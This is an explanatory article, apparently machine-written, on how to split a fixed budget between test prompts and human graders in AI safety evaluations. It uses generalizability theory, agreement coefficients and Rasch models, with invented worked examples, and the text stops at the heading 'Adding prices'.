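# Human Grading of AI Safety Evaluations: More Prompts or More Graders on a Fixed Budget

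## Scores, prompts and graders in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model gives harmful responses. Most of the models tested are language models, the programs behind chatbots. Evaluators send the model a set of test inputs, called prompts, and human graders judge each response safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of those judgements that are "unsafe". Developers use it to compare versions of a model or decide whether one is fit for release.

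The rate is an estimate. A different set of prompts would have produced a somewhat different rate for the same model, and so would a different set of graders, because people disagree, sometimes sharply, about what is unsafe. Testing more prompts and having more graders judge each response both cost money, so anyone with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

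In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people in mental distress. The researchers wrote 90 messages that such a person might send, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the writer described them. They sent every message to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and three psychiatrists graded all 360 responses against a shared rubric. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Their graders answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

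A *prompt* is one test input together with the model's response to it; many papers call this an "item". A *grader* is a person who judges responses, and a *grade* is one grader's judgement of one response.

In an invented evaluation small enough to check by hand, three graders each graded the same four prompts, scoring 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

| Prompt | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
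| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Share unsafe | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Six of the 12 grades are 1, so the unsafe rate is 50%. With the same model, replacing prompt 1 with one whose response all three graders call safe lowers the rate to 3 out of 12, or 25%. Keeping prompt 1 but replacing Chloe with Dev, who calls only the response to prompt 1 unsafe, lowers the rate from 50% to 4 out of 12, or 33%, again with the same model.

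Many evaluators take a majority vote on each prompt before they average. In this table, that makes the effect of changing the grader look bigger. With Chloe on the panel, the majority rates prompts 1 and 4 unsafe, so the unsafe rate is 50%. With Dev instead, the majority rates only prompt 1 unsafe, and the rate is 25%.

Real evaluations are larger, though not always by much. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a manual check with 30 prompts per model and four graders. With 30 prompts and 0/1 grades, one prompt can change the rate by at most 3.3 percentage points. If all four graders grade every response, each supplies a quarter of the grades, however many prompts there are.

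### What the score is for

Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and there are at least four possibilities.

The simplest aim is to estimate one model's unsafe rate. The prompts then represent all the prompts the evaluator might have written, and the graders represent all the people who might have graded. An unusually provocative set of prompts or an unusually strict panel of graders raises the estimate.

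Ranking two models is less sensitive to the choice of prompts and graders. If both models answer the same prompts and the same people grade both, a strict grader or a hard prompt lowers both scores, so much of the distortion cancels when the scores are compared. Some distortion remains because certain prompts are unusually hard for one model and not for the other, an effect statisticians call the *model-by-prompt interaction*. In a comparison on a handful of prompts, a few of these can determine which model ranks higher.

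An evaluator may instead have to decide whether one particular response is unsafe, for instance because it will serve as a reference answer. Grades of other responses provide little information about this one, so the evaluator has to spend the money on more grades of the response itself. Differences between prompts add sampling error when an evaluator estimates a rate, but they are what the evaluator needs to detect when sorting safe responses from unsafe ones.

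Finally, the evaluator may want to describe the spread of opinion about a response. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 grades for each of 990 chatbot conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly even, with 15 to 25 each. A small panel can easily miss such a split, because three graders drawn at random from an evenly split population will all agree one time in four, making the response look like a clear case. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, also distinguish matching the majority vote from capturing the range of opinion, because the two goals call for different ways of spending the same budget.

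### Two meanings of "more graders"

*N* is the number of prompts, *K* is the number of grades per prompt, *M* = *N* × *K* is the total number of grades, and *R* is the number of different people who supplied them. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) study how to choose *N* and *K* when *M* is fixed. For example, 300 grades could come from 300 prompts graded once each, 100 graded three times each or 30 graded ten times each.

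In a *crossed design*, every grader grades every prompt, so *R* and *K* are equal. The psychiatrists' evaluation was crossed, with *N* = 90 for each model and *K* = *R* = 3. In a *rotating design*, each prompt goes to only some of a larger pool of graders, so *R* is larger than *K*.

The DICES data of Aroyo and colleagues contain one set of each kind. In the first, all 123 graders graded all 350 conversations, because the researchers wanted to compare demographic groups on identical material. They later excluded 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. In the second, 173 graders shared 990 conversations, and each conversation got 60 to 70 grades. These numbers are very large for the field. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, is closer to what a working budget allows. Eighteen people shared 3,000 model outputs, and only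 a subset of the outputs went to more than one person, so *R* is 18 and *K* is mostly 1.

"More graders" can mean more grades per prompt or more different people, and the two have different effects. Suppose an evaluator buys three grades for each of 100 prompts. Three people could grade everything, or 60 people could grade five responses each. *K* is 3 and *M* is 300 either way. Graders differ in *severity*, the standard term for a grader's general tendency to call responses unsafe more or less often than others do. Suppose one grader calls responses unsafe 30 percentage points more often than the others. In the panel of three, that person supplies a third of the grades and raises the unsafe rate by 10 points, compared with half a point in the pool of 60. Adding another thousand prompts doesn't reduce the 10-point increase if the same three people grade them.

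That improvement requires no extra grades, but 60 people take longer to recruit and train than three, and for some subjects it may not be possible to find 60 qualified people. Rotation also makes graders a little harder to compare, because one who happens to draw five awful responses will look severe.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measurement procedure gives the same answer when repeated on the same thing. *Validity* is whether the procedure measures what the people using it think it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A safety evaluation would have the same problem if its graders misread their instructions and graded the user's request instead of the model's reply. They might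 agree with one another on nearly everything, but the resulting unsafe rate would be the share of requests they judged unsafe.

Evaluators mostly report reliability as agreement between graders. The simplest figure is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases in which grades match. Papers differ in which grades they compare. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts graded every response independently, and all three agreed on 97.88%. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports 72.6%, but this is the share of individual human grades that matched a label a language model had already assigned, and the responses were deliberately borderline. The two figures therefore don't show that one panel was better than the other.

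Percentage agreement also has a weakness that bites hard in safety work, which is that two people who both say "safe" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they can recognise an unsafe response. *Cohen's kappa*, a coefficient for two graders, corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

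Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each grader assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In the invented table, Ana and Ben agree on three of the four prompts, so $p_o$ = 0.75. Ana says "unsafe" a quarter of the time and Ben half the time. By chance they would both say "unsafe" in 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of cases and both say "safe" in 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so $p_e$ = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

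In a more worrying case, two graders each flag five of the same 100 responses but have no flags in common. They still agree on 90% of the responses, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which works for larger panels and for numerical scales, is the share of the variance in grades that reflects real differences between the things graded. ICC(2,1) gives that share for a single grader and ICC(2,*k*) for the average of *k* graders. For the invented table, the values are 0.45 and 0.71. The second is higher because averaging three people's grades reduces the effect of each person's quirks.

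All of these coefficients are useful when people grade independently. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts graded without seeing each other's answers or the model's name, and the researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputed cases. Calculating it afterwards would show very little about how consistently the first two experts graded.

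Good agreement between graders can't show that the whole evaluation is reliable, because it measures only how far the grades would change with other graders, not with other prompts. If the three graders in the table had agreed on every response and found two of the four unsafe, kappa would be 1. The standard error of the 50% rate (roughly, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth) would still be 25 percentage points, because there are only four prompts. To compare the effects of prompts and graders on one scale, the evaluator has to split the variation in grades by source, into what statisticians call *variance components*.

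### Error and honest difference

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why graders disagree. Graders may misunderstand the task or make mistakes in carrying it out. The written policy may be vague. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a response may quote such language to teach someone about it. Or graders may understand the policy but hold different values about what is unsafe. The paper points out that a majority vote treats all three alike. Mistakes and misunderstandings call for better training and checking, a vague policy for clearer wording, and different values for a deliberate decision about whose views should count.

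There is good evidence that graders simply make mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues ran their study of 990 conversations twice, four months apart, and 19 graders took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. A few may have changed their minds, but that is unlikely to explain 3,199 contradictions.

There is also good evidence that graders can honestly disagree. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists, they found that each was applying a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. The researchers conclude that a larger panel would not resolve this kind of disagreement. That seems right if the goal is a single correct verdict on each response. But estimating what share of psychiatrists would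 object to a response does require more psychiatrists, and three are very few.

It is uncertain how much grader disagreement is error and how much is legitimate variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human comparisons between chatbot responses. Graders disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The graders were judging which response was preferable, which probably leaves more room for taste than judging safety does. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate error from legitimate variation by collecting graders' explanations and then having people validate them, but acknowledges that the field lacks a sound theory for telling the two apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check on whether a set of grades fits one shared truth or several individual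 ones.

Spending the budget on more grades averages out random slips, but not a misreading that the whole panel shares or a difference in values. Where graders differ in values, the average grade approaches the share of objectors in the population they came from, so the evaluator should choose that population deliberately.

### The habit of three to five grades

Most evaluators don't work any of this out. They commonly collect three to five grades per prompt, according to both the 990-conversation study and the DICES paper. Korn and Welty, who use simulations to challenge this practice, put the usual range at one to five.

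Pandita and colleagues trace the number to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), a study of whether cheap online workers could replace experts in labelling text for machine learning. In its best-known experiment, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers then tested how many workers' ratings they had to average to track the experts as well as a single expert did. It took four workers across all the ratings together, two for anger and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten were not enough.

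So the figure of four was an average over very different tasks, none of which involved safety. It is an estimate of how many amateurs it takes to label one item, such as a headline, as well as an expert would. Someone estimating a model's unsafe rate also has to decide how many prompts to label, which the 2008 experiment did not test because it held the number of headlines fixed at 100.

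## How generalizability theory divides the variance

An evaluator choosing between more prompts and more graders needs to know how much error comes from each. Classical test theory, the older statistical account of measurement in psychology and education, can't supply that, because it writes an observed score as

$$X = T + E$$

where $T$ is the true score and $E$ is a single random error. If a team repeats an evaluation with new prompts and new graders and the unsafe rate moves by eight points, all eight points go into $E$, and the team still doesn't know which of the two to buy more of.

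*Generalizability theory* splits $E$ by source. Lee Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on it in 1963, and Shavelson and Webb wrote their 1981 review, *Generalizability Theory*, to commemorate that article. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers instead date the theory from a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, by Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*, is a longer treatment.

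Generalizability theory took its arithmetic from analysis of variance, which was already decades old. Cronbach and colleagues contributed a new description of what a test score is meant to estimate. Someone who uses a test score rarely cares about the particular questions or examiner, since others would have served as well. They want the average over all the questions and examiners they would have accepted, which the theory calls the *universe score*. For a safety evaluation, this is the unsafe rate over every prompt and grader the evaluator would accept, and the evaluator has to specify which those are.

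Each source of variation that the evaluation samples from, such as prompts or graders, is a *facet*. A *G-study* is a pilot that estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A *D-study* uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs, without new data. Neither study uses significance tests. Brennan (2003) stresses in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that the theory is about estimating variance components and using them, so the aim is to estimate how much graders differ rather than to test whether they do.

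### One model: prompts, graders and a remainder

For a single model, the grade that grader $g$ gives on prompt $p$ is

$$X_{pg} = \mu + a_p + b_g + e_{pg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the universe score. The prompt effect $a_p$ is how far the average grade on this prompt, over all acceptable graders, lies above or below $\mu$. The grader effect $b_g$ is the grader's severity, also measured relative to $\mu$. The remainder $e_{pg}$ is the part of the grade that these terms don't account for. The variances of the three effects, $V_p$, $V_g$ and $V_e$, are the variance components, and they add up to the variance of a single grade.

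The remaining variance combines the grader-by-prompt interaction with plain inconsistency. For example, a grader of ordinary severity may be unusually strict about medical advice, which is an interaction. Inconsistency includes slips that the same grader wouldn't make the next day. Separating the two requires the same person to grade the same response twice, ideally having forgotten it by the second time.

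Most language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the evaluator collects one response per prompt, every grader sees the same response, so an answer that happens to be bad raises all their grades. $V_p$ therefore includes the random variation in the model's responses, which can't be distinguished from the variation between prompts. To separate the two, the evaluator has to send each prompt to the model several times and have the responses graded. The variation between prompts can then be estimated from the differences that persist across repeated responses.

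The evaluator's aim determines whether it is worth separating the variation between prompts from the variation between responses to the same prompt. If every prompt is new and gets one response, both kinds of variation average out at the same rate as prompts are added, so the evaluator can leave them mixed. If the prompts are a standard set that nobody intends to generalize beyond, only the variation between responses is error, so the evaluator has to know its size.

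*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) reviews studies in which pupils attempted the same tasks on different days. Pupils' rankings on a single task changed a lot between days, but their averages over several tasks changed little. Something similar may hold for language models, though studies of pupils can't establish that.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

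Suppose six graders each grade the same 40 responses, each to a different prompt. The numbers below are invented, but they are about the size you would get from 0/1 grades if a fifth of them were "unsafe".

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 39 | 0.450 | $V_e + 6V_p$ | 0.060 | 37.5% |
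| Graders | 5 | 0.490 | $V_e + 40V_g$ | 0.010 | 6.25% |
| Remainder | 195 | 0.090 | $V_e$ | 0.090 | 56.25% |

A mean square is a measure of spread that analysis of variance produces for each source. The grader mean square is 40 times the variance of the six graders' averages, so that variance is 0.490 / 40 = 0.01225. Even equally severe graders would have somewhat different averages, because each has quirks and slips on particular prompts, and over 40 prompts these contribute 0.090 / 40 = 0.00225. Subtracting leaves 0.010 for severity. The same reasoning applied to prompts gives the general recipe:

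$$\hat V_g = \frac{0.490 - 0.090}{40} = 0.010 \qquad \hat V_p = \frac{0.450 - 0.090}{6} = 0.060$$

The square root of 0.010 is 0.1, so a typical grader's unsafe rate is about 10 percentage points away from the average grader's.

That figure is very rough because it comes from only six graders. If severities follow a normal distribution and the remainder is known to be exactly 0.090, a 95% confidence interval for the grader component runs from about 0.0025 to 0.07, so the typical distance from the average grader could be anywhere from 5 to 27 points. The interval for the prompt component, which rests on 40 prompts, is proportionally much tighter, from about 0.035 to 0.11. In simulations by Smith that Shavelson and Webb describe, a facet needed at least eight members for stable estimates. Here that means eight graders, and many pilots have fewer.

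With the components in hand, the error of the model's average follows by dividing each one by the number of independent draws behind it. In a crossed design with $N$ prompts and $R$ graders,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{V_p}{N} + \frac{V_g}{R} + \frac{V_e}{NR}$$

For the pilot, the error variance of the average is 0.00150 + 0.00167 + 0.00038 = 0.00354, which gives a standard error of 6.0 percentage points. Graders account for only 6% of the variance in single grades but 47% of the error variance of the average, because there are only six graders, compared with 40 prompts. The remainder's share falls from 56% to 11% because it averages out over all 240 grades. The standard error would be about 5 points if the grader component were at the bottom of its interval, and about 12 if it were at the top.

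### Agreement and the precision of an average

In this pilot the single-grader intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1), is

$$\frac{V_p}{V_p + V_g + V_e} = \frac{0.060}{0.160} = 0.375$$

With an ICC(2,1) of 0.375, a single grader would be a poor guide for a verdict on one response. Averaging the scores of all six graders raises the reliability to 0.78, which is ICC(2,6).

If the evaluator runs a larger evaluation under the same conditions, in which 50 people each grade 20 of 1,000 prompts, with one grade per prompt, the single-grader ICC is still 0.375. But the variance of the model's average is 0.060/1,000 + 0.010/50 + 0.090/1,000 = 0.00035, so the standard error is 1.9 points. An evaluator can therefore estimate a model's unsafe rate quite precisely while having little idea which individual responses are unsafe.

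The two figures differ because differences between prompts count as signal in the ICC but as sampling error in the model's estimated rate. Shavelson and Webb report that Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal generalized this into a principle they called symmetry, under which any facet can be the thing measured and the others then become sources of error. Adding some blatantly harmful and some blatantly harmless responses to a set of middling ones therefore tends to raise the ICC and make the estimated rate less precise.

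### Several models

When several models answer the same prompts and the same people grade all of them, the single-grade variance has seven components:

$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{mp} + \sigma^2_{mg} + \sigma^2_{pg} + \sigma^2_{mpg}$$

$\sigma^2_m$ is the variance from real differences between models. $\sigma^2_p$ and $\sigma^2_g$ are the variances from prompt difficulty and grader severity, averaged over models. With one response per model and prompt, the model-by-prompt interaction $\sigma^2_{mp}$ also includes random variation in responses, because each model produces its own. The model-by-grader interaction $\sigma^2_{mg}$ might come from a grader who dislikes one model's breezy tone. The grader-by-prompt interaction $\sigma^2_{pg}$ covers a grader's quirks on particular prompts, whichever model is answering, and $\sigma^2_{mpg}$ is everything left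 over.

A study of one model can't see these distinctions. Its prompt component is really $\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{mp}$, its grader component is $\sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{mg}$, and its remainder is $\sigma^2_{pg} + \sigma^2_{mpg}$. That doesn't matter for the model's own rate, but it matters a great deal for a comparison. Subtracting model B's grade from model A's, for the same prompt and grader, gives

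$$X_{Apg} - X_{Bpg} = (m_A - m_B) + (mp_{Ap} - mp_{Bp}) + (mg_{Ag} - mg_{Bg}) + (mpg_{Apg} - mpg_{Bpg})$$

Prompt difficulty, grader severity and the grader-by-prompt interaction have all dropped out, but the interactions that involve the model are still there.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the pilot's 0.060 for prompts consists of 0.040 for shared difficulty and 0.020 for the model-by-prompt interaction, its 0.010 for graders of 0.008 and 0.002, and its remainder of 0.030 and 0.060. With 40 prompts and six graders, the standard error of the difference between two models depends on what they share:

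| What the two models share | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, different graders | 8.4 points |
| Same prompts, different graders | 7.1 points |
| Same prompts, same graders | 4.7 points |

Teams routinely compare models on the same prompts but may forget to keep the same graders. For instance, a team might test a new model in the autumn with a new panel and compare its rate with one from the spring. In this example, the team would lose most of the benefit of sharing. Even if the team hired unlimited graders, the standard error with 40 shared prompts would still be 3.2 points, all of it from the model-by-prompt interaction.

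Generalizability theory calls the error that affects comparisons *relative error*:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpg}}{NR}$$

The variance of a difference between two models is twice this, because each contributes its own. If the evaluator instead compares a model with a pass mark, say an unsafe rate of 30%, nothing cancels, and the appropriate quantity is *absolute error*:

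$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_g}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pg}}{NR}$$

Each has a matching coefficient between 0 and 1, the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between models. The *generalizability coefficient* uses relative error and the *index of dependability*, written $\Phi$, uses absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{\text{rel}}} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{\text{abs}}}$$

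*The Generalizability-Theory Core*, from the AI evaluation software aiEvalR, recommends the generalizability coefficient for ranking systems and the dependability coefficient for deciding whether a system meets a fixed standard.

In the invented example, the relative error variance is 0.00108 and the absolute error variance is 0.00354. If the models' true rates have a variance of 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 7 points), the generalizability coefficient is 0.82 and $\Phi$ is 0.59. The grades would therefore be fairly reliable for ranking the models but less reliable for judging whether a model meets a pass mark.

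Both coefficients depend on which models are compared. If the true rates were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the generalizability coefficient would fall to 0.27 even though the measurements were just as precise. Brennan therefore advises reporting the error variances as well. For a pass mark, another version of $\Phi$ adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to both numerator and denominator. With models averaging 20% and a pass mark of 30%, it comes to 0.81, because most models are far enough from the pass mark that moderate error doesn't matter. Shavelson and Webb note that this version can be well above zero even when the models don't differ at all.

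### A case where the raters agreed

Brennan's review of performance assessments includes data that show how much agreement between raters can differ from reliability. In a California science assessment, pupils did five practical tasks, such as classifying leaves and testing lake water, and three raters scored every result from 0 to 4. The pupils correspond to the models in a safety evaluation, the tasks to the prompts, and the raters to the graders.

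The variance between pupils was 0.298. The pupil-by-task interaction was larger, at 0.493, because pupils who did well on one task often did badly on another. Rater severity contributed 0.003, the pupil-by-rater interaction was too small to measure, and the residual was 0.148. These components predict a high correlation, about 0.84, between two raters who score the same single task. But one rater's score on that task has a reliability of only about 0.32 as a measure of a pupil's ability in science. The usual agreement coefficient includes the pupil-by-task interaction as signal, because both raters see the same performance, even though it is error when estimating how the pupil would do on other tasks.

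In the D-study for these data, five tasks scored by three raters give a generalizability coefficient of 0.73, with fifteen scores per pupil. Using ten tasks and one rater raises the coefficient to 0.82 and requires only ten scores per pupil.

A psychiatric study that Shavelson and Webb describe had a similar pattern. Two interviewers spoke to each of 20 disaster survivors, and two raters then judged the interviews for anxiety. The survivor-by-interviewer interaction (1.82) was almost as large as the variance between survivors (1.84), while the survivor-by-rater interaction was only 0.27. The survivors' relative anxiety scores therefore depended more on who interviewed them than on who rated the interviews.

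These proportions may not hold for safety grading. The Californian raters had a detailed scoring guide and training, and Brennan credits both for their consistency. He contrasts these raters with teachers in studies from 1912 and 1913, who gave widely different marks to the same essays and geometry answers. We would need data on safety grades to tell whether safety graders are closer to the Californian raters or to those teachers.

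### Binary grades, negative estimates and fixed panels

The additive equation fits 0/1 grades imperfectly. A severe grader can't add 10 percentage points to the probability of an "unsafe" grade if everybody already calls the response unsafe. Severity is more naturally treated as a shift in the log-odds of an "unsafe" grade. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 2% only to 5%. On the probability scale, the same shift therefore appears partly as severity and partly as a grader-by-prompt interaction.

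The total variance of 0/1 grades also depends on the share graded "unsafe". It is 0.16 when that share is 20% and 0.02 when it is 2%, so variance components estimated in a pilot on provocative prompts don't apply to a model that rarely gives unsafe responses.

None of this invalidates the standard error of the rate in this evaluation. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance of 0/1 responses divides exactly on the probability scale if each facet is sampled independently, and that this doesn't require normal distributions. The choice of scale can still change the smaller components. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated components for a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on both scales. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance on both, but the share due to the wording of the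 instructions rose from 2.7% on the probability scale to 6.1% on the log-odds scale.

*Negative estimates* occur easily in small pilots. If the grader mean square in the example had been 0.070, the estimated grader component would have been (0.070 − 0.090) / 40 = −0.0005, but a variance can't be negative. With a true component of 0.010 but only three graders, roughly one pilot in six would produce a negative estimate. The usual remedy, which Cronbach and colleagues suggested, is to replace it with zero. Because this zero is a convention, it doesn't prove that the graders are equally severe. Shavelson and Webb add that the replacement biases the estimates, and they favour Bayesian methods that rule out negative values from the start.

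An estimated variance component can also be positive when the true component is zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tests for this in its study of whether AI models' preferences change with the method used to elicit them. The researchers simulated studies of the same size as their own in which the method had no effect, and measured how large a component their estimators still returned. A safety team could do the same with simulated graders of equal severity before concluding that a small grader component is real.

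The analysis so far treats the graders as a sample from a larger population. If they are instead a *fixed panel*, the only people whose judgement counts, their severity is part of the standard and not error. In the one-model pilot, the term $V_g/R$ then disappears and the standard error falls from 6.0 to 4.3 points. Brennan gives an example with fixed prompts, using invented data on three essay questions and two raters. Treating the questions as the only ones of interest raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 and $\Phi$ from 0.68 to 0.86. In both examples the scores are unchanged, and the error is smaller because the conclusion covers only those graders or those questions.

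Some psychometricians have argued that test items aren't really sampled at random. Shavelson and Webb quote Jane Loevinger's 1965 objection that experts select the items rather than drawing them from a catalogue. They reply with Bruno de Finetti's idea of *exchangeability*, which lets a facet count as random if the evaluator would have been equally content with other members of it. This gives a workable test for graders. If a company's six-person policy team defines what the company means by "unsafe", nobody else can stand in for them and the panel is fixed. But if the evaluator reports that "clinicians" found 20% of responses unsafe, other clinicians would have done just as well, so the standard error has to include the variation between clinicians.

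Messing explicitly treats automated graders as fixed because researchers usually pick particular ones on purpose, and he reports the differences between them as sensitivity to the design. His intervals still include the variation needed to generalize to new graders. In simulations where the target was a fixed panel, 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The opposite error, treating a sample of graders as a fixed panel, makes intervals too narrow.

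### Many-facet Rasch models

Generalizability theory estimates how much graders vary in severity, but doesn't correct anyone's grades. *Many-facet Rasch models*, another tool from educational testing, estimate the severity of each individual grader. For 0/1 safety grades, the basic form is

$$\log \frac{P_{mpg}}{1 - P_{mpg}} = \theta_m + \delta_p + \lambda_g$$

where $P_{mpg}$ is the probability that grader $g$ calls model $m$'s response to prompt $p$ unsafe, $\theta_m$ is the model's tendency to be unsafe, $\delta_p$ is how provocative the prompt is and $\lambda_g$ is the grader's severity. Working in log-odds deals with the problem of probabilities near 0 and 1. It also allows the evaluator to adjust for an uneven allocation, as when one model's responses happened to go mostly to strict graders. For grades with several levels, Stanford AIMS Lab describes a related model with thresholds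 between adjacent levels, so that a grader who almost never gives the top grade simply has a high top threshold.

The basic Rasch equation has no interactions. A grader who is strict only about medical advice, or a prompt that only one model fails, shows up as misfit, which the evaluator has to look for. A standard error that ignores the model-by-prompt interaction will be too small for generalizing to new prompts. The Rasch model can be combined with generalizability theory, though. Stanford AIMS Lab adds the interactions to a Rasch model and treats each effect as a draw from a population. The variances of those populations are generalizability theory's components on the log-odds scale.

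Each grader's severity is also harder to estimate than the equation implies. In the pilot, each person gave 40 grades, so the remainder alone gives a grader's average a standard error of about 5 points, compared with a typical difference in severity of 10 points. In a rotating design, graders need to overlap on enough prompts for the model to separate the effect of a strict grader from that of a batch of provocative prompts. The estimates also only place graders relative to one another. If the whole panel is stricter than the population it came from, every $\lambda_g$ can shift by the same amount without changing the model's fit, and the adjusted unsafe rate will still be too high.

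## The best split of a fixed budget

The invented pilot of 40 prompts and six graders gave variance components of 0.060 for prompts, 0.010 for graders and 0.090 for the remainder. An evaluator can use these components in a D-study to compare ways to split the budget before spending it.

### Four ways to use 1,200 grades

Suppose that every prompt gets the same number of grades and every grader does the same amount of work. In a rotating design, the error variance of the unsafe rate is then

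$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{V_p}{N} + \frac{V_g}{R} + \frac{V_e}{M}$$

A crossed design is the case in which $R = K$, so that $M = NR$. Here is what the formula predicts for four evaluations of about 1,200 grades each:

| Design | Prompts | Graders | Grades per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, small panel | 400 | 3 | 3 | 6.0 points |
| Crossed, larger panel | 85 | 14 | 14 | 3.9 points |
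| Rotating | 400 | 30 | 3 | 2.4 points |
| Rotating | 1,200 | 30 | 1 | 2.1 points |

With three graders and 400 prompts, 94% of the error variance comes from the graders' severity. Replacing the panel of three with a pool of 30 reduces the standard error from 6.0 points to 2.4, even though the evaluator still buys three grades for each of 400 prompts. Spreading the pool's 1,200 grades over three times as many prompts reduces it only a little more, to 2.1. With these variance components, the total number of graders matters much more than the number who grade each prompt.

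Buying fewer grades can even reduce the error. If ten graders each grade the same 30 prompts, their 300 grades give a standard error of 5.7 points, slightly lower than that of the 1,200 grades from three people. *Minimizing the number of observations* (1988) calls this result paradoxical under classical test theory, which has a single error term. The smaller design does better here because it has more graders, who were scarce in the larger one.

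The pool of 30 only helps this much if the work is shared evenly. Suppose graders work at their own pace, and one does half of the 1,200 grades while the other 29 split the rest. That person's severity then has half the weight in the unsafe rate. The grader term rises from 0.00033 to 0.0026, about what a panel of four would give, and the standard error for 400 prompts goes from 2.4 points back up to 5.3. The evaluator can prevent this by capping the number of grades per person.

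### The best crossed design

Some evaluators need a crossed design anyway, for instance because they want to compare groups of graders on identical material. They can still choose its shape. With $M$ fixed, the number of graders is $R = M/N$, and the remainder contributes $V_e/M$ whatever the shape. That leaves

$$\frac{V_p}{N} + \frac{V_g N}{M}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows and the second rises, because every added prompt takes grades away from the size of the panel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

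$$N = \sqrt{M \times \frac{V_p}{V_g}}$$

For 1,200 grades, the best number of prompts is √(1,200 × 6), or about 85, which leaves 14 graders. Prompts and graders then each contribute about 0.0007 to the error variance.

Woodward and Joe (1973) solved this problem for educational tests in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability in multi-facet decision studies*. Their formula has the same form, but with interaction components in place of $V_p$ and $V_g$ because they wanted to rank people. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989) reworked one of their examples, a test with 400 observations per person, in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*. Woodward and Joe had chosen 40 questions and 10 raters, which gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.9595. Sanders and colleagues found that 36 questions and 11 raters give 0.9596 with four fewer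 observations per person. They acknowledge that the improvement is trivial, which shows that the exact numbers matter little near the optimum.

### When only grades cost money

In a rotating design the evaluator can choose $N$ and $R$ separately. If prompts are free and the pool of graders is already in place, the only question is how to spread $M$ grades. Since $N = M/K$, the error variance is

$$\frac{K V_p + V_e}{M} + \frac{V_g}{R}$$

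This rises with $K$, so one grade per prompt is best. A second grade of the same response averages out only the remainder, while a grade of a response to a new prompt also averages out the differences between prompts. The result holds whatever the sizes of the components, as long as prompts differ at all.

If recruiting people were also free, the evaluator would have 1,200 people each grade one response, and the standard error would be 1.2 points.

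The argument applies to estimating a rate, not to deciding whether a particular response is unsafe. It also covers only random error, and errors that bias every grader in the same direction can change the answer. The most obvious objection is that both prompts and graders cost money.

### Adding prices

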